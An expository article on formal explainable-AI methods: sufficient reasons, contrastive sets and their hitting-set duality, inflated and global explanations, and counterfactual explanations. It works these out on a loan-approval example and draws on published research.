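# Does the classification stay the same when features outside the explanation change?

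## The claim, its terms and a worked example

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or loan approved and loan refused. People often explain why a classifier put an input in a particular class by naming a few parts of that input. For example, they might say an email went to spam because of the words "free" and "prize". This explanation implies that the email would still have gone to spam if the rest of it had been different.

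That implication is a factual claim about the program, and anyone who can run the program can start to check it by keeping the named parts, altering the rest, and seeing whether the class stays the same. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people, have expressed the idea in similar ways. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, ask which parts of an input can be fixed so that we can "arbitrarily toggle" the others without changing the decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for rules that keep a prediction the same, so that changes to everything else "do not matter". *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024), a paper on image classifiers, starts instead with the irrelevant parts, which can take any possible value. In its example, an applicant might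 be told that the decision would be the same whatever their gender.

### The terms

A classifier's input is a list of features, each with a set of allowed values. An instance is an input with one value for each feature, and here it always means the input whose classification someone wants to explain. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) treats decision trees, neural networks and Bayesian networks as functions from inputs to classes. Two programs that assign the same class to every input therefore count as the same classifier, even if they work differently inside.

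Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. One of Darwiche's examples is a classifier that uses the results of three medical tests to compute the probability that a patient is pregnant, and answers yes if the probability is at least 0.90. The score can change a lot without changing the class, and the claim here is only about the class. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) studied boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and choose the class by the sign of the sum. They found that explanations that guarantee the class often cover inputs on which the model is much less confident than it was on the original input.

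An explanation, for present purposes, is a subset of the features, together with the values those features have in the instance. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call this explanation by feature selection. They contrast it with feature attribution, which gives every feature a number for its importance. The features outside the explanation are the free features. The claim is then a single sentence:

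*For every input that agrees with the instance on the features in the explanation, the classifier gives the same class as it gives the instance.*

In symbols, let $f$ be the classifier, $v$ the instance and $S$ the set of features in the explanation. The claim is

$$\forall x:\ \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \Rightarrow f(x) = f(v).$$

The same condition appears, with different symbols, in Létoffé and colleagues' paper and in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which applies it to the nodes of a network. A set of features that meets the condition is a sufficient set. The set of all features is always sufficient, because nothing is left to vary, so the interesting case is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. This is called a sufficient reason.

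The claim is hard to prove mostly because it covers every input that agrees on the named features. A single such input in another class refutes it, but a proof has to cover all of them, and twenty free yes/no features already allow about a million combinations. The meaning of "every input" also depends on which values the free features may take. For now, any combination of allowed values counts, however odd.

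### A loan rule and two applicants

Take a lender who looks at four features, each 0 or 1: whether the applicant has an income, has steady employment, has a guarantor, and has defaulted on a loan before. The lender approves the loan if

$$(\text{income} \wedge \text{employment}) \vee (\text{guarantor} \wedge \neg\,\text{default}),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". So there are two routes to approval. An applicant can have both an income and a job, or can bring a guarantor and a clean record. Of the sixteen possible applicants, seven get the loan.

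Applicant A has income 1, employment 1, guarantor 1 and default 0. A satisfies both routes, so the lender approves. Applicant B has income 0, employment 1, guarantor 0 and default 0. B has a job and a clean record but satisfies neither route, so the lender refuses. The table shows the decision when one feature changes and the other three stay the same.

| Feature changed | Decision for A (originally approved) | Decision for B (originally refused) |
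|---|---|---|
| income | approved | approved |
| employment | approved | refused |
| guarantor | approved | approved |
| default | approved | refused |

People who ask "why?" about a decision like this may be asking different questions, and comparing the two applicants helps to distinguish them.

One kind of explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision. For A, income and employment together guarantee approval. If both are fixed at 1, the lender approves all four of the applicants that remain possible, whether or not they have a guarantor or a past default. The guarantor and the clean record also guarantee approval, so A's approval has two separate explanations with no feature in common. Having more than one explanation is ordinary, and a real classifier's decision can have many more than two. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the party of a member of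 the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, and for one Republican they found 30 minimal sets of votes that each settle the classification. The shortest contain nine votes, and the classifier would still classify the member as Republican under all 128 combinations of the other seven. For B, the only minimal set that guarantees refusal is no income and no guarantor. The missing income rules out approval through income and employment, and the missing guarantor rules out approval through a guarantor and a clean record.

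Another question is which changes would alter the decision. B would get the loan by gaining either an income or a guarantor. As the table shows, no single change would make A lose the loan. A would have to lose both routes, which takes one change to income or employment and one to guarantor or default. There are four such pairs, and one of them, removing the income and the guarantor, makes A identical to B.

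These two questions can have different answers. A's income and employment guarantee approval, yet A could lose both and still get the loan through the guarantor. Features that are sufficient for a decision therefore need not be necessary for it. The difference is easy to miss in B's case because income and the guarantor appear in both answers.

The remaining question is how strongly the score reacts to each feature. If the score is the decision itself, 1 for approved and 0 for refused, then A's score does not react to any single feature. Suppose instead that the lender's program counts the open routes and approves anyone with at least one. Every decision is the same as before, but A's score is now 2, and each of the four single changes lowers it to 1, so the score reacts equally to every feature. The answers about guarantees and about changes are unchanged, because they depend only on the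 decisions.

### Why single changes are not enough

A's approval depends on all four features, but A's column in the table doesn't show this because it changes only one feature at a time, and A still qualifies by the other route. Without the guarantor, income and employment each become decisive, and without the income, the guarantor and the clean record each do. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) raises the same objection to methods that vary each input in turn with the others fixed, which cannot measure how features interact. The "for every" sentence gives the correct result for A. An explanation with no features fails, since the lender refuses some applicants, and so does any explanation with only one feature.

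Changing all the free features together is not a reliable test either. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) give a small classifier with three yes/no features, X, Y and Z, that outputs yes when Z is true and X and Y agree. When all three are true, the output is yes. Someone who suspects that Z alone is the reason might keep Z true and flip both X and Y. The output would still be yes because X and Y still agree, but flipping only one of them would have changed it to no.

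*Relevant Irrelevance* illustrates irrelevance by changing the irrelevant features as far as possible, on the grounds that a small change would not make the point clear to a user. This is a reasonable way to show irrelevance to a person. As evidence that the features are irrelevant, however, it covers only one input out of many, and in Darwiche and Hirth's example the furthest input is the one that hides the problem.

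### What a failed test reveals

Suppose the lender tells A, "We approved you because you have an income and a guarantor." Both facts are true, and the rule uses both features. If these stay fixed while A's job status and default history vary, the lender approves A in three of the four combinations. It refuses A when A has no job and a past default.

So there are two possible applicants who match on everything the explanation named and who get different decisions. The classifier is a function, and it cannot give different outputs for identical inputs, so the difference must come from a feature that the explanation did not name. This reasoning has nothing to do with loans in particular. Whenever a stated explanation fails the test, it has left out something the model used. (Someone who tried only the first three combinations would have missed it.)

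An applicant can use an explanation that passes to rule out changes that won't help. If B learns that having no income and no guarantor is enough for a refusal, B knows that no change in employment or credit history will help while those two features stay the same.

Chagas and colleagues warn that three widely used explanation tools can pick out features as relevant even though other inputs with the same values for those features get a different prediction. The tools are LIME, which approximates a model near one instance with a simple weighted sum; SHAP, which divides the output among the features with a formula from game theory; and the anchors of Ribeiro and colleagues. Létoffé and colleagues make a stronger case against SHAP by constructing small models in which one feature alone guarantees the prediction, yet that feature's exact SHAP score is zero.

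Ribeiro and colleagues had a related complaint about LIME, which they had introduced in 2016. They trained a model to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, and it classified "This movie is not bad" as positive. A list of word weights for that sentence can leave a reader thinking that "not" pushes sentences towards positive in general, but it doesn't always. They replace the weights with a rule: if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model will almost always answer "positive". "Almost always" here means that the answer stays the same on at least 95% of altered inputs.

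Holding some features fixed and changing the rest can also expose a model that ignores what a person would assume it relies on. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues tested a system that answered questions about a photograph. Asked "What animal is featured in this picture?", it answered "dog". Most people would guess that the word "animal" affected the answer. But when the researchers kept only the word "What" and replaced the others with random words of the same grammatical type, the system also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?"

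### Where the idea comes from

The logic is much older than machine learning. In Boolean logic, which deals with functions of true/false variables, an implicant of a function is a set of conditions that makes the function true whenever they all hold. It is a prime implicant if, after dropping any one condition, the rest no longer guarantee that the function is true. For the loan rule, "income and employment and guarantor" is an implicant of approval but not a prime one, because the guarantor is unnecessary. The prime implicants are the two routes to approval. Willard Quine used prime implicants in 1952 in a method for simplifying Boolean formulas, and Edward McCluskey extended the method in 1956. Later, as Darwiche and Hirth note, AI researchers used them to describe which states of a faulty device's components are compatible with its behaviour.

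Shih and colleagues introduced prime implicants as explanations of classifier decisions in 2018. They converted Bayesian network classifiers into decision diagrams that give the same yes or no on every input, then searched for the prime implicants that match the instance. Prime implicants describe the whole function, so only those that match the instance explain its decision. For example, the lender's refusal has four prime implicants, each combining either no income or no job with either no guarantor or a past default. B matches only the combination of no income and no guarantor, so that is B's explanation.

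Shih and colleagues called these sets PI-explanations, and Darwiche and Hirth renamed them sufficient reasons. A second group of researchers arrived at the same sets through abduction, reasoning from an outcome back to what would explain it, so much of the literature calls them abductive explanations, or AXps. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) treats the two approaches as equivalent but prefers abduction because it extends more easily to features with more than two values and to models that predict a number.

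## Sufficient reasons and contrastive sets

The features in a sufficient reason must guarantee the class, and none of them can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Some papers call a set that meets only the first condition a weak abductive explanation.

The second condition can be checked by removing each feature on its own, without testing every smaller set. Any set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient, because an input that agrees with the instance on all the features of the larger set also agrees on those of the smaller one. So if a set stops being sufficient whenever one feature is removed, no smaller part of it is sufficient.

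A sufficient set from which no feature can be removed is not necessarily the smallest sufficient set. Shih and colleagues introduce their explanations as the "smallest subset" that makes the other features irrelevant, but their formal definition only requires that no feature can be removed. In one of their examples, a classifier decides university admissions from four yes/no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam, and good grades. It admits a student who has all four, and that decision has three sufficient reasons. One consists of work experience and good grades. The other two each have three features: first-time status, the exam, and either work experience or good grades.

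### The reasons for A and B

Applicant A has an income, a job, a guarantor and no past default. No single feature guarantees A's approval, so the search starts with pairs. The table lists all six pairs and shows how changing the other two features could lead to a refusal.

| Features kept at A's values | Values of the other two that lead to refusal |
|---|---|
| income, employment | none |
| guarantor, default | none |
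| income, guarantor | no job, past default |
| income, default | no job, no guarantor |
| employment, guarantor | no income, past default |
| employment, default | no income, no guarantor |

Two pairs of features are sufficient for A's approval, {income, employment} and {guarantor, default}. Any set of three features contains one of these pairs, so it is also sufficient, but it includes a feature that isn't needed. The two pairs are therefore the only sufficient reasons for the approval.

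B has a job and a clean record but no income and no guarantor. The only sufficient reason for B's rejection is {income, guarantor}, because B could be approved if either feature were free to change.

A's reasons match the two routes in the lender's formula, but reasons can't always be read off a rule. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a rule that outputs yes if X and Z are both true, or if Y is true and Z is false. When all three are true, {X, Z} is a sufficient reason and appears in the rule. {X, Y} is also a sufficient reason, although it doesn't appear there, because if X and Y stay true, one half of the rule applies whichever value Z takes. According to Darwiche and Hirth, the algorithm that Shih and colleagues used can miss reasons of this sort. If so, the 30 reasons that Shih and colleagues found for one Republican's voting record may be an undercount.

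### Reading a sufficient reason

A single decision can have more than thirty sufficient reasons. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, trained boosted-tree models on six public datasets and listed every sufficient reason for each instance they examined. The average number per decision ranged from 1.8 on lending data to 59.2 on the German credit data. Each reason guarantees the decision, but someone who receives one of 59 could have received a different one from another program, perhaps with no features in common.

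Darwiche and Hirth deal with this by joining all of a decision's sufficient reasons with "or", and they call the result the complete reason. It is "no income and no guarantor" for B and "income and employment, or guarantor and no default" for A. They also restrict the word "because" to decisions with a single sufficient reason. On their definition, the lender refused B because B had no income and no guarantor. No "because" statement about A is correct, although a lender would naturally say that it approved A because of the income and the job.

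This matters most when someone reads an explanation as a list of what the model uses. Darwiche and Hirth describe another admissions classifier, which requires good grades plus at least one of three things: passing the exam, being male, or coming from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. The university could truthfully explain her admission by her grades and her exam. The classification stays the same when features outside that explanation change, since she would be admitted whatever her sex or hometown. But her grades and hometown are also a sufficient reason, and the classifier uses hometown. Nancy and Heather are both women with good grades who failed the exam. The classifier admits Heather, who comes from a rich hometown, and rejects Nancy, who doesn't.

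Darwiche and Hirth turn this into two theorems about protected features, which are features such as gender that should not affect a decision. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features could alter it, and they prove that this happens exactly when every sufficient reason for the decision contains a protected feature. Lisa's decision is unbiased because one of her reasons contains none. They call a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision, and they prove that this happens exactly when some sufficient reason for some decision contains a protected feature. Lisa's other reason contains one, so the classifier is biased even though its decision about her is unbiased.

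An auditor can't reverse that argument to clear a classifier from one decision. B's refusal has only one sufficient reason, which includes neither employment nor default history, yet the lender's rule uses both. To show that a model never uses a feature, an auditor has to check its decisions on other inputs too.

Changing a feature in a sufficient reason doesn't necessarily change the class, as A's income has shown. In a real example from the voting records, one of the shortest sufficient reasons for the Republican's classification consists of nine votes, including a yes on a bill about the right to sue under the Superfund law. Shih and colleagues also found that the classifier would still classify this member as Republican if the member reversed four yes votes, including the Superfund vote.

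Minimality guarantees only that, for each feature in the reason, some input matches the instance on the rest of the reason but falls in another class. For A's income, this input is an applicant with a job but no income and no guarantor. The feature matters in that situation, which may be very different from the instance's own.

### Contrastive sets

To find out what could have changed the outcome, one needs a different kind of set. A contrastive set is a set $C$ of features such that some change to them, with everything else left alone, alters the class:

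$$\exists x:\ \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \notin C\big) \wedge f(x) \neq f(v).$$

As with sufficient reasons, no smaller set inside $C$ may have the same property. So every feature in $C$ has to change, because if one could keep its old value, the set without it would also have the property.

B's contrastive sets are {income} and {guarantor}. A's are the four pairs of changes described earlier: {income, guarantor}, {income, default}, {employment, guarantor} and {employment, default}.

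A contrastive set lists features without giving their new values, and it guarantees only that some new values would change the classification. A counterfactual explanation also gives the values. These add nothing for yes/no features, which each have only one other value, but they add a lot of information for features such as age or salary.

The class after the change can be any class other than the original one, so with two classes there is only one possibility. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with more than two classes, in which students are graded on marks from 0 to 10. The final score is the larger of the mark for an optional research project and a coursework mark weighted 30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework. A score of 9 or more earns an A, 7 or more a B, and 5 or more a C. One student has 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the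 homework and 8 on the project. The coursework mark is also 8, so the grade is a B.

The only sufficient reason for this grade is {quiz, project}. The project mark of 8 guarantees at least a B. The quiz mark of 5 limits coursework to 8.5 even with perfect marks elsewhere, which rules out an A. The contrastive sets are {quiz} and {project}, because a perfect score on either would raise the grade to an A.

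Now suppose someone asks why the student got a B and not a C. Changing one mark can't produce a C, because either the project or the coursework stays the same and still earns a B. A C requires a lower project mark and a lower quiz or exam mark, so the answers are {quiz, project} and {exam, project}. Ignatiev and colleagues call these targeted contrastive explanations and distinguish them from basic ones, which allow a change to any other class.

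### How each kind of set determines the other

Each of A's contrastive sets contains at least one feature from every sufficient reason, as in any classifier. A set "hits" a collection of sets if it shares at least one feature with each of them. It is a minimal hitting set if removing any of its features would make it miss at least one of them. Ignatiev and colleagues state the theorem that the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa.

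A set of features *can alter the class* if changing only those features can change the instance's class. The proof uses the fact that a set $S$ is sufficient exactly when the features outside $S$ cannot alter the class. This holds because $S$ fails to be sufficient exactly when some input in another class agrees with the instance on $S$, and such an input differs from the instance only outside $S$.

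The rest follows in a few steps:

1. If a set can alter the class, removing unneeded features from it one by one leaves a contrastive set. Conversely, any set that contains a contrastive set can alter the class, by the same change.
2. So $S$ is sufficient exactly when no contrastive set lies wholly outside $S$.
3. That is the same as saying that every contrastive set has at least one feature in $S$, so the sufficient sets are exactly the sets that hit all the contrastive sets. The minimal ones are the sufficient reasons.
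4. In the other direction, a set $C$ can alter the class exactly when the features outside $C$ are not sufficient, which means that they contain no sufficient reason. Every sufficient reason then has at least one feature in $C$. The minimal sets with this property are the contrastive sets.

The argument requires only that the classifier give each input one class. It would also work if some combinations of values were impossible, as long as both definitions left out the same ones.

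We can check this on A by looking for a set that hits all four contrastive sets. A set that lacks one feature from {income, employment} and one from {guarantor, default} misses the contrastive set made of those two features. For example, a set without income and guarantor misses {income, guarantor}. A set that hits all four must therefore contain all of {income, employment} or all of {guarantor, default}, and these two pairs are A's sufficient reasons. For B, a set must contain both income and guarantor to hit both {income} and {guarantor}.

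As Ignatiev and colleagues point out, the theorem covers only basic contrastive sets, and the student example shows why. The answers to "why not a C?" were {quiz, project} and {exam, project}. Their minimal hitting sets are {project} and {quiz, exam}, and neither guarantees a B. With only the project mark fixed, for example, the student could get an A by improving on the quiz. Each of these hitting sets does guarantee that the grade won't be a C, which follows from the proof if we treat "C" and "not C" as the only two classes.

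#### What follows from the theorem

A sufficient reason can only hit a contrastive set with one feature by including that feature. So the features that can change the class on their own are exactly those that appear in every sufficient reason. These features come closest to what people usually mean by "the decision depended on this". A's approval has no such feature, and B's refusal has two.

Ignatiev and colleagues used this to study a classifier that separates real handwritten digits from fakes made by an image generator. The classifier was right on about 80% of test images. For one real image of a 6, they found many pixels, mostly at the edges, that could each change the answer to "fake" on its own. The generator tends to leave a few grey pixels at the edges, which real images seldom have, and the classifier had learned to detect that flaw. By the theorem, every sufficient reason for classifying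 this image as real must contain all of those pixels, and the researchers could conclude this without listing any sufficient reasons.

The two kinds of set can differ greatly in number. If a decision has ten sufficient reasons with two features each and no features in common, it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ contrastive sets, each with ten features. The difference was much smaller on the six datasets. On each one, decisions had more contrastive sets than sufficient reasons on average, but less than twice as many. The contrastive sets were also smaller, with an average size of 1.4 to 3.6 features depending on the dataset, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for the sufficient reasons.

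Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer contrastive explanations because they are shorter. Shorter explanations are easier to read, but a single contrastive set shows only one way to change the class. To learn which changes leave the class the same, a user needs a sufficient set or the complete list of contrastive sets.

#### Its origin in fault diagnosis

Ignatiev and colleagues take the theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which describes how to find the broken parts of a device. An engineer starts by assuming that every component works and finds that this contradicts what the device is doing, so some groups of components cannot all be working. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the behaviour, and it must include at least one member of every such group.

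The same reasoning applies to a classifier, with feature values in place of components. For A, the assumptions are "has an income", "has a job", "has a guarantor" and "has no past default". Adding the false statement "the lender refuses" produces a contradiction. A sufficient reason is a minimal group of assumptions that contradicts the refusal, and a contrastive set is a minimal group whose removal makes the refusal possible. Logicians had long-standing algorithms for finding both kinds of group in contradictory formulas, and Ignatiev and colleagues could adapt these to classifiers with small changes.

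### How far the named features may move

So far, the features in an explanation have stayed at exactly the instance's values, which makes some explanations too narrow. A quiz mark of 5 and a project mark of 8 guarantee the student's B, but a reader might wonder whether a quiz mark of 5.5 would too. Izza and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation that gives a patient's height as 1.825 metres is less useful than one that gives a range from 1.75 to 1.84 metres.

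Their solution is the inflated explanation. It starts from a sufficient reason $S$ and gives each feature in it a set of permitted values $E_i$, which includes the instance's own value:

$$\forall x:\ \big(x_i \in E_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \Rightarrow f(x) = f(v).$$

Each $E_i$ has to be as large as possible, so that adding any further value would break the guarantee. For the student, Izza and colleagues' program returns a quiz mark between 0 and 6.6 and a project mark between 7 and 8.8. Both upper limits are slightly low because the search moves in steps of 0.2, and the exact limits are a quiz mark below 6⅔ and a project mark below 9. Unlike the plain version, the inflated version also shows that the quiz matters only because a high mark could raise the grade, since a mark of 0 would leave the grade unchanged.

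Inflation does nothing for yes/no features. If income could take either value without affecting the guarantee, it would be superfluous and would not be in the sufficient reason. On other data, inflation can usually widen the ranges. Izza and colleagues tested random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on 38 datasets and found wider ranges on all but three. Inflation doesn't make explanations shorter, though, and they can still be a lot to read. On a sonar dataset with 60 features, the average sufficient reason contained about 36 of them.

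A sufficient reason can also have more than one inflated version, depending on which feature the program widens first. In an example from Darwiche, a decision tree answers yes or no from a person's age and body mass index (BMI), and it answers yes for someone aged 42 with a BMI of 28. Both features are needed for that answer. If the program widens age first, it can include every age from 18 upwards, but then only BMIs of 27 or more. If it widens BMI first, it can include every BMI from 25 upwards, but then only ages of 40 or more, so neither version contains the other.

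Darwiche's general reason includes both versions, joined by "or". It is the weakest condition that guarantees the class and is built from true statements about the instance, combined with "and" and "or". These statements may allow several values, such as "the blood type is A or B". The complete reason is defined the same way, except that its statements may mention only the instance's exact values, so the two reasons are the same when every feature is yes/no.

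When features can have more than two values, the general reason can include features that a sufficient reason leaves out. Rob is a patient with diabetes, blood type A and low weight, and a classifier predicts that he has a certain disease. His diabetes and blood type guarantee the prediction, so his weight is irrelevant as long as his blood type stays at A. The general reason also covers blood type AB, and it includes weight because Rob would then get the same prediction provided that his weight was not normal.

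### Conditions that hold for every matching input

A sufficient reason explains one decision, but it guarantees the same decision for every input that matches it. For the congressional classifier, Shih and colleagues counted 506 sufficient reasons, each with 9 to 13 votes, across 65,536 possible records.

One can therefore drop the instance and ask directly for conditions that guarantee a class. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, a 2026 conference paper, define a global sufficient reason for a class $c$ as a condition $\varphi$ such that

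$$\forall x:\ x \text{ satisfies } \varphi \Rightarrow f(x) = c.$$

Their conditions can compare features with each other as well as with fixed values. In their example, a bank approves anyone who has stable employment and whose debt status equals their credit status. This rule covers people with no debt and a poor credit history, and people with debt and a good credit history. A single list of feature values could describe either group but not both.

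A global sufficient reason need not be minimal. Even a condition that no input satisfies qualifies, because it never leads to a wrong class. Calautti and colleagues therefore look for maximal conditions, and they consider two meanings of "maximal". A maximal condition can be one that covers the largest number of inputs, or one for which no other valid condition covers all the same inputs and more.

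The two meanings pick out different conditions even for the loan rule. The conditions "income and employment" and "guarantor and no default" cover four applicants each, and no valid condition covers more. Together they account for all seven approvals, because A satisfies both. Another valid condition requires that the applicant has a job, that income equals default, and that income differs from guarantor. It covers two applicants. One has an income, a past default and no guarantor, and the other has no income, a clean record and a guarantor. The lender approves them by different routes. No valid condition covers these two and anyone else, so this one is maximal in the second sense. But it is nearly useless as an explanation, because it describes a coincidental pattern in the features instead of the two simple routes to approval. Allowing conditions to compare features shortens some descriptions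 but makes others hard to interpret.

Calautti and colleagues note that Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) used the term "global sufficient reason" differently, for a single set of features that is sufficient for every input, whatever the features' values and whatever the class. This requirement is much stronger. In the loan rule, each of the four features decides the outcome for some applicant, so only the set of all four meets it.

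## Counterfactual explanations and what they leave open

B has learned that having no income and no guarantor was enough for the refusal. B probably now wants to know how to get the loan. A counterfactual explanation describes an applicant the lender would approve who differs from B in only one or two details.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that companies should give people counterfactual explanations of both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even though, in their view, the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, contains no legally binding right to an explanation. The internals of a modern model can involve millions of variables, which a layperson can't follow and a company may want to keep secret. A counterfactual shows only how the decision depends on facts about the person. In their example,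 a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because they earn £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000.

### Finding a nearby input

The bank's answer would be much less useful if it had named £450,000, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that works. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for an input $x$, let $t$ be the score the applicant needs, and let $v$ be the instance. The search looks for an input $x'$ that makes

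$$\lambda\,(s(x') - t)^2 + d(v, x')$$

as small as possible. The first term penalises inputs whose score misses the target, and $d$ measures the distance from the instance. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the first term counts, and the search raises it until the score is close enough to the target. To calculate $d$, one adds up the changes in the individual features, after dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies in the data. Without this division, a change of £1,000 in income would count a thousand times as much as a change of one year in age.

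Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, consider only inputs that already have the wanted class, and among these they minimise

$$\|x' - v\|_1 + \lambda\,\|x' - v\|_0 .$$

The first term is the total size of the changes. The second counts how many features change, because people can usually work on only a few things at once. Changes that nobody could make, such as lowering the applicant's age, are also excluded.

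A decision often has more than one good counterfactual explanation. B could get the loan with a single change, either gaining an income or finding a guarantor. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, since the nearest one may depend on something the person can't change.

### The condition that drops out

Wachter and colleagues include the condition that "all other variables had remained constant" in their definition of a counterfactual explanation. Their example sentence for the loan applicant leaves it out, as most people would in conversation.

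The omission matters for B. Suppose the lender says, "If you had an income, we would approve you." This is true if everything else about B stays the same. But B might give up the job and live on the rent from a flat. B would then have an income but no job and no guarantor, and the lender would refuse again, even though B had made the change it described.

In *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, Liu and Lorini (2021) use two Latin phrases to distinguish counterfactuals from sufficient reasons. A counterfactual holds *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal"), which means that every feature except the changed ones keeps its value. A sufficient reason holds *selectis paribus* ("selected things being equal"), which means that the features in the reason keep their values and all the others may change.

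A counterfactual describes a single input, so anyone who can run the program can check it with one run. B's sufficient reason covers four inputs, and B can conclude from it that a change in credit history alone won't help. B can't conclude this from the counterfactual about income, because it keeps credit history fixed. For the same reason, B can't learn from it whether a future default would undo the benefit of having an income.

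Liu and Lorini also compare counterfactuals with contrastive sets. If all features are yes/no, each contrastive set gives a true counterfactual. The reverse is guaranteed only when the counterfactual changes one feature. "If you had an income and a guarantor, we would approve you" is true of B, but {income, guarantor} is not a contrastive set, because either change alone would have been enough.

### The closest possible world

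Philosophers studied "if it had been..." sentences long before anyone applied them to classifiers. B could have had an income in many ways, and the lender would approve B in only some of those cases. This leaves open whether the sentence "if B had an income, the lender would approve B" should count as true.

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 said that a counterfactual, a sentence of the form "if A were true, B would be true", is about the possible situations most similar to the actual one. It is true if B holds in all the most similar situations in which A holds. This fits how people ordinarily talk. If someone says that a match would light if struck, striking one under water doesn't prove them wrong.

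Liu and Lorini apply this to classifiers by treating each input as a possible world. The more features two inputs share, the closer they are. The closest input to B that has an income also has a job, no guarantor and no default. The lender approves it, so the sentence is true. A version of B with rental income and no job is two changes away, so it doesn't count under the closest-world reading. The sentence can therefore be true and still be poor advice for someone whose other circumstances may change.

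The definition leaves open what "closest" means. If closeness depends on the number of changed features, a pay rise of £1 is as small a change as a pay rise of £1 million. Wachter and colleagues don't settle the question, and they note that philosophers have debated measures of closeness for decades without agreeing on one.

A complete closest-world explanation has to list every input at the smallest distance that has a different class. For B, the list is "an income or a guarantor". A's list has four entries, one for each pair of changes that leads to a refusal. With numerical features, the list can be infinite.

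### Attaching the features that must stay fixed

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, add to each recommended change the conditions under which it is certain to work. Their explanation has three parts:

- a set $C$ of features to change;
- a witness $y$, which is an input in another class that differs from the instance only on $C$;
- a support $D$, which is a set of features that must keep the instance's values.

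The three parts have to satisfy

$$\forall x:\ \big(x_i = y_i \text{ for all } i \in C\big) \wedge \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in D\big) \Rightarrow f(x) \neq f(v),$$

and no smaller set inside $C$ may work as the set of changes. Any feature outside both $C$ and $D$ is free. If there are more than two classes, one can also require a particular new class.

B has two explanations of this kind. In the first, $C$ is {income}, the witness has an income, a job, no guarantor and no default, and $D$ is {employment}. The lender would approve B if B had an income and kept the job, regardless of guarantor or default. This explanation includes the employment condition that was missing from the lender's sentence. In the second, $C$ is {guarantor} and $D$ is {default}. The lender would approve B if B had a guarantor and still had no default, regardless of income or employment.

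If $D$ contains every unchanged feature, the formula covers only the witness, and the explanation is an ordinary counterfactual. If $D$ is empty, the change alters the classification whatever values the other features take. For example, A was approved, but if A lost both the income and the guarantor, the lender would refuse, whatever A's job status or credit history.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the possible sets $C$ are exactly the contrastive sets. One direction is easy because any contrastive set satisfies the formula if every other feature stays fixed. The new information is in the support, and a smaller support makes the explanation more useful.

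#### The algorithm

The algorithm first finds the change and then the support.

1. Let every feature change, and take any input in another class as the first witness.
2. Go through the features one at a time. If some input in another class has the instance's value for this feature, and for all the features already restored, restore this one too and use that input as the new witness. The features that remain unrestored are $C$.
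3. Now fix every feature at the witness's value. Go through the features outside $C$ one at a time, and release each one if the remaining fixed features still guarantee the witness's class. Those that can't be released form $D$.

For B, the algorithm can take the features in the order guarantor, default, employment, income. Some approved applicants have no guarantor, so it restores B's value for that feature. Some of these applicants also have a clean record, and some of those also have a job, so it restores B's values for default and employment too. No applicant who shares these three values with B and has no income gets the loan, so income has to change. The witness is the applicant who differs from B only in having an income.

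The algorithm then starts from the witness's four values. It releases the guarantor and the default record, because an income and a job are enough for approval. It can't release employment, because that would allow an applicant with an income but no job and no guarantor, who would be rejected, so the support is {employment}. If income had come first in the order, the algorithm would have found the guarantor as the change and the clean record as its support.

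The changed features and the support together form a sufficient reason for the witness's class. Changing the features in a contrastive set turns B into an approved applicant, and a sufficient reason for that applicant's approval shows which features B has to keep.

The third step does not test whether features in $C$ can be released, and Ignatiev and colleagues prove that such tests are unnecessary. Suppose a smaller group of the witness's values guaranteed the witness's class without including everything in $C$. Then changing only the features of $C$ in that group would make the instance match the witness on the whole group. The instance would take the new class with fewer changes than $C$ requires. This is impossible because $C$ is a contrastive set, and no smaller part of it can change the class.

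With four features, B's explanation takes seven questions, four about changes and three about releases. In general, an explanation takes at most twice as many questions as there are features. The questions can be hard to answer because each release requires a proof about every input that remains possible.

### Tests on 3,755 predictions

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features, using up to 200 instances from each and 3,755 in total. For each instance, they explained the classifications made by an ensemble of boosted trees and by a small neural network with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. They ran the tests on a laptop, with a five-minute limit for each explanation.

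The algorithm finished every time. On the tree ensembles it took 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 1.5 seconds for a sufficient reason and 0.8 seconds for a contrastive set. On the neural networks it averaged 0.3 seconds, though the slowest case took 28 seconds.

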